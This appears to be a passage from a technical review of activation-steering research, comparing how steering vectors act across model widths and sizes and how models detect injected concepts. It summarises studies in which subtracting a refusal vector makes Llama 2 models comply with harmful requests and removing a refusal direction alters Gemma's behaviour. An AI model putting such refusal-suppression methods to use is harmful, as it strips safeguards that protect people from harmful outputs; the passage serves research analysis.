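The paper's main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, including formality and politeness. It compared v with v + u, where u was a random vector perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to score the text. On average, the scores differed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. With 100 prompts per condition, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.11, so the effects of the two vectors were hard to tell apart. But v + u contains all of v, and the experiment never tested u alone, so it doesn't show that a perpendicular vector can replace the original.

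The paper describes u in this test as having length 1, which would make it negligible next to a much longer v. A separate test on the next-token scores made u as long as v. Adding u to v then moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as v alone had moved them from those of the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that u scatters the scores in many directions without consistently pushing the trait in any of them, which the width theory would also predict.

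They also report that adding u moved the scores 27% to 53% less than a random vector did, but the random vector replaced v instead of being added to it. Replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length changes the activations √2 times as much as adding that vector would. If the model responded equally to all directions, adding u would therefore move the scores 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as the random replacement. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, so most of the reported difference may come from the size of the change, not its direction.

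Another comparison did use vectors with different directions. The cosines between the difference of means and the main axis of variation in the activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts got similar trait scores. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 pointed in partly opposite directions, so in a linear model their effects should have differed. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

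Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space has no effect on the output. They measured the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, not the Jacobian. As in the earlier example of two networks that agree on ordinary inputs, a direction in which activations never vary on those inputs can still have a large effect when steering adds it.

All of this is consistent with the theory. At width 4,096, if v has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of a trait score, its effect is about six times that of a typical random vector of equal length, so adding the random vector to v changes the effect by only about a sixth. Several perpendicular vectors can also each work on their own, because their squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so as many as 100 of them could each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same gradient.

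### Alignment with a named output

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a shared component of this kind. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether an action was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with the answers labelled A, B and C. On training prompts, they computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' scores with respect to the activation about three-quarters of the way through each model's layers. They found between 2 and 16 directions that captured most of these gradients, and split each steering vector into the part within those directions and the rest.

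The part of the steering vector within them had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on new prompts. The rest, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%. Per unit of length, the first part was over 200 times as effective. A vector made directly from the average gradient had a cosine of only 0.33 with the steering vector, yet at equal length it had about twice the effect. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and still work through the same small component.

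That component was mostly aligned with the answer letters rather than their meanings. When Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters, a vector built when C meant "expected" still tended to favour C. On another moral-judgement dataset, however, the vectors followed the meaning. A vector can evidently align well with one output but poorly with the behaviour it is named after.

"Aligned" therefore needs a named output score and a measurement made before steering. If g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation at the steered layer, alignment can be defined as the cosine

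c = g·v / (‖g‖‖v‖)

A typical random vector has a cosine of about 1/√n, so a small push along the steering vector should have |c|√n times the effect of an equal push along a random one. Taking Gao and colleagues' cosine of 0.33 as a rough value of c gives a ratio of about 20 in their models. The cosine between two steering vectors is a poor substitute for c. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, its correlation with how far one behaviour's vector shifted another behaviour was only 0.29, probably because most of a vector's length can lie in directions that have little effect on the behaviour.

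This definition can fail for strong steering. In Gao and colleagues' tests, first-order predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.83 to 0.96. But when Shih and colleagues removed the component of their much longer function vectors along the gradient, the effects barely changed, staying at about 0.55 in Qwen and 0.80 in Llama. They call this test inconclusive because the lengths of their control vectors missed a preset tolerance by about one part in 10,000. The result still suggests that the gradient at the unsteered activation does little to predict the effect of such a large push, since an error that small seems unlikely to explain it.

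For a tiny push, the ratio |c|√n follows from calculus and would hold in any network. The width theory adds the expectation that, in models trained with feature learning, c stays roughly constant as the width n grows, so a steering vector's advantage over random noise grows in proportion to √n. If c fell as 1/√n, the advantage would not grow. A test would have to measure c for the same concept and output score in models that differ only in width, which none of these studies did.

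## Steering compared across models of different sizes

In most model families, larger models are both wider and deeper, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of width. These comparisons can still show whether larger models respond to steering more, less or differently, but the results so far conflict. Steering effects rose with size in the Pythia models Billa studied, and linear predictions became more accurate with size in GPT-2, but refusal steering was weaker in larger Llama 2 models.

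### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their examples were harmful requests with two lettered answers, one refusing and one complying. They built a difference-of-means vector from these examples at every layer and rescaled it to the average length of the differences within individual pairs. They then added or subtracted the vector at every token position, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the probability of refusing.

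Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers in all three models. Its peak effect fell with size, and Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters in billions. The curve has three adjustable constants and the study has three model sizes, so a close fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. A constant plus a power of x could pass through the same points.

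The formula gives y = 0.208 at 7 billion parameters, 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion. About 92% of the decline comes between the two smaller models, so the claim that larger models are harder to steer rests mainly on that pair. The formula also fails for small models if y is a change in probability, because it predicts a change of more than 100 percentage points for any model below about 2.3 billion parameters.

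Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at every size. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, which left more room to move them away from it. This ceiling could also explain part of the decline with size. If steering shifts the gap between two answers' scores by 1, a refusal probability of 50% moves by 23 points in either direction, but a probability of 95% rises by only 3 points or falls by about 7. If the larger models started out more certain, an equal shift in the scores would look like weaker steering. Reporting the change in the scores would remove this ambiguity.

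### Whether extra layers drown out the vector

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows the steered layer. They compare this effect to a single thought having less influence on a longer train of thought.

The fitted values do not follow the number of layers. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so a vector added 40% of the way up passes through about 19, 24 and 48 more. If every layer removed the same share of the effect, the drop from 0.208 to 0.091 over five extra layers would require a loss of about 16% per layer. At that rate, another 24 layers would leave an effect of about 0.0015 in the largest model, but the fitted value is 0.081.

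Residual-network theory does not predict this kind of drowning out either. The residual stream carries the vector forward unchanged, so if later branches do not respond to the vector, they can shrink it relative to the stream only by making the stream longer. If every block adds the same amount to the stream's squared length, the stream is about 1.6 times as long at the end as it was 40% of the way up, so the vector's relative size falls by about 37% regardless of the model's depth.

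Depth would matter if the residual stream grew by a fixed percentage per block, as it does in most trained models. With growth of 4.4% per block, the steering vector's final size relative to the stream would be 19% lower in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the smallest model, and a further 64% lower in the largest. The fitted effects fell by 56% and then by 11%, so the larger drop came at the first increase in model size rather than the second.

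These calculations do not rule out every version of the explanation, because later blocks might cancel the vector and the rate of growth might differ between the models. Ali and colleagues measured only the final answers. Recording how much of the vector remains after each block would test their idea directly.

### Comparing pushes of equal relative size

The steering vectors may also have differed in length relative to the residual stream across the three Llama 2 models, because they were rescaled using the length of the differences between prompts, not the length of the stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* measured this ratio in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A difference-of-means vector was 12% to 27% as long as the stream, with no clear dependence on model size. If the ratio varied as much in Llama 2, and the effect of steering were proportional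 to it, that variation alone could make the effect 2.3 times smaller in one model than in another.

In the Qwen3 models, the effect of steering rose steadily with size when the researchers used raw vectors, a fixed layer and the probability of the first target token as the measure. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. In the corrected test, the researchers scaled each steering vector to the length of the residual stream vector. They chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They measured how far steering towards a concept such as Paris raised the log-probability of words for that concept relative to words for a control such as Tokyo. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

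That interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers resampled the concepts but not the models. The average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 in order of model size. The slope of a straight line fitted to these averages has a standard error of about 1.3 per doubling, so the data can't rule out a large trend in either direction.

Steering still worked in all five models tested with more than 14 billion parameters, the largest of which had 72 billion. The effect was 11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B, which looks like the decline in Llama 2. But in Gemma 2 it rose from 21.0 with 9 billion parameters to 22.9 with 27 billion. The search over layers and strengths was coarser for the larger models, so it may have missed their best settings.

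Two models of similar size can need very different steering strengths. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured the typical difference between activations for different medical topics, which had a length of 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 667 in the smaller Gemma-3-4B. A steering vector long enough to steer Qwen was about 2% of the typical difference in Gemma. At that strength, it changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, and a random vector changed 12. At 55% of the typical difference, steering changed 118 answers. If the strength had not been rescaled to Gemma's activations, the model would have seemed immune to steering. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B needed a range of strengths about ten times as wide as models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

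Results for longer answers are also mixed. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated or sycophantic text as training data for safety classifiers. On a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety, the smaller model did significantly better in eight of 16 combinations of concept and method, and the larger one in two. Both models were tested at the same ten steering strengths, but the main tests steered every layer, so the larger model, which has more layers, was steered at more points. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model family. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested steering a model's choice of software tool. Steering worked in every instruction-tuned model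 with at least 4 billion parameters but less evenly in smaller ones, and a larger model was not always better.

### A 70-billion-parameter model that returns to the question

Larger models may respond to steering in a different way, even if they don't respond less. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activations into many features, each with its own direction. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation while the steering was still on. The new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics, so the steering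 still had some influence.

McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery *endogenous steering resistance*. They counted it only when a model explicitly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. The rate was below 1% in each of the other four models (Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2). Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

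For each model and steering direction, McKenzie and colleagues looked for the strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. This calibration prevents a model from appearing resistant merely because it was steered more weakly. However, the experiment cannot show whether the largest model is harder to steer off topic, because the strengths were chosen to push all the models about equally far off. In a separate sweep of ten strengths, Llama-3.3-70B recovered most often slightly below the calibrated value. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text repetitive.

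Vectors from the activations of random Wikipedia articles also produced a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the result is not specific to sparse autoencoders. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, but removing random features with similar activity did not lower it.

McKenzie and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. The models also differed in where they were steered, which was 41% of the way through the layers in Llama-3.3-70B and between 48% and 62% in the others. That left 47 blocks after the steered layer in the largest model and 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers moved to the earlier layer in the largest model because it gave clearer examples of recovery, and they acknowledge that this could have introduced bias.

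How often a model restarts also depends on the prompt. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed a digression raised the share of its answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but did not raise the share of restarts that improved the answer.

### Corrections that pass through generated text

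The theory of how perturbations spread describes a single pass through the network. For a given text, it relates a steering vector to the scores for the next token:

scores = f(text so far, αv)

The Jacobian gives the rate at which the scores change with α when the text is fixed. During generation, however, each token the model picks becomes part of the input to every later pass. Steering therefore affects each new token both directly, through the activations, and indirectly, through the tokens already written. The choice of token is discrete, so the indirect effect has no derivative to calculate.

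McKenzie and colleagues used a prefilled-text control to separate the effect of off-topic text from the effect of continued steering. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers from the steered model, gave them to the same model as the start of its answer, and let it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering seems to make corrections both rarer and worse.

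The preceding text explains less of what happens after the restart. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared three continuations under steering. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length from the unsteered model. The text that the model itself wrote after its correction scored 54.5. Part of this advantage may come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage. The rest may come from internal mechanisms that the restart triggers.

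Restarts would be hard to forecast even with a perfect single-pass theory. If 7.4% of 300-token answers contain a restart, the average chance of one starting at a given token is about 0.026%. Forecasting restarts would require estimating this small probability accurately and predicting which texts the steered model is likely to write.

This kind of self-correction cannot explain the decline in Llama 2, because those tests used a single answer letter, which left no earlier output to correct.

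### Detecting an injected concept

In some experiments the model's task is to report the steering itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the activation for a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for 100 other words. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before the word appeared in its answer and then named the concept correctly.

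Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually did not report weak injections, while strong ones made it talk about the concept or produce garbled text. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

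Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best, but capability was not strongly related to success among the other models. Lindsey says the set of models was not well controlled. The study orders the models by release date, which roughly matches capability, and does not relate success to parameter count.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. These are among the largest open models with published results across a range of steering strengths, from 3 to 11 for Llama and from 3.5 to 6 for Qwen. Among coherent answers, the detection rate varied across layers from 4% to 32% in Llama and from 4% to 54% in Qwen, with no false positives in 50 and 30 control trials, respectively. Llama, the larger model, did not do better, although the two models come from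 different developers.

The models identified the concept correctly much less often, at most 14% of the time at any layer in either model. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't reliably identify it. Some of the apparent detection may also be a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, injections led Qwen to say in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Still, detection rates were higher than in all the controls at some layers.

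A linear theory also fails qualitatively for detection. In a linear response, subtracting a vector would reverse its effect, but Lindsey found that subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the difference between two concept vectors in both directions in Gemma3-27B. For concepts that the model usually detected, both directions triggered detection in 23% of pairs. This kind of symmetrical response comes from curvature, which the Jacobian omits.

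### What else changes with size

The comparisons differ in how they set the size of the push and in what changes along with the model's size.

| Comparison | How the push was set | Other differences | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues: Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Length of the differences between prompts | Width, depth | Weaker |
| *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*: Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Fraction of the stream's length | Width, depth, separate training runs | No clear trend |
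| Deshpande and colleagues: OLMo-2, 7B and 32B | Same strengths in both models | Width, depth, number of pushes | Usually worse or no clear difference |
| McKenzie and colleagues: Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2B to 70B | Equal damage to the first attempt | Width, depth, developer, training, steered layer | More recoveries in one model |
| Lindsey: Claude models | Best setting for each model | Training and other undisclosed details | Most detection in the most capable models |

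Each way of setting steering strength measures something different. Scaling the vector to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length tests how sensitive a model is to a given relative disturbance. Scaling it to the length of the activation differences between prompts tests how much a natural contrast can do. Choosing strengths that do equal damage to each model tests what a model does once steering has disrupted it. A model could therefore look weaker on one measure and unchanged on another. Even with equal relative sizes, the vectors may differ in alignment, because researchers have to build a new one for each model.

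Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can matter more than size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. The raw model and the version trained on example answers could not tell injected trials from controls. The ability appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. In Gemma3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 11% to 64% and false positives from 0% to 7%, with no change to the model's width or depth. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering, which it did in 95.5% of cases without false positives.

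Changing the prompt can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model about it, with and without a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection. The document raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with the document, but Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost the same size, fell from 75% without it to 38% with it. Tests with the document alone would suggest that detection improves with size in Qwen models and fails in the large Llama model.

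Training data is harder to separate from size, because developers often change the data between releases and seldom publish it in full. Comparing models within one release reduces this problem, but width and depth still change together. From the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, the width rises from 4,096 to 8,192 and the number of blocks from 32 to 80.

For this pair, the width theory predicts that a steering vector's advantage over a random vector of equal length will grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, if alignment stays constant. The relative size of an unadjusted steering vector varied by a factor of more than two among the Qwen3 models, which would be enough to hide such a change.
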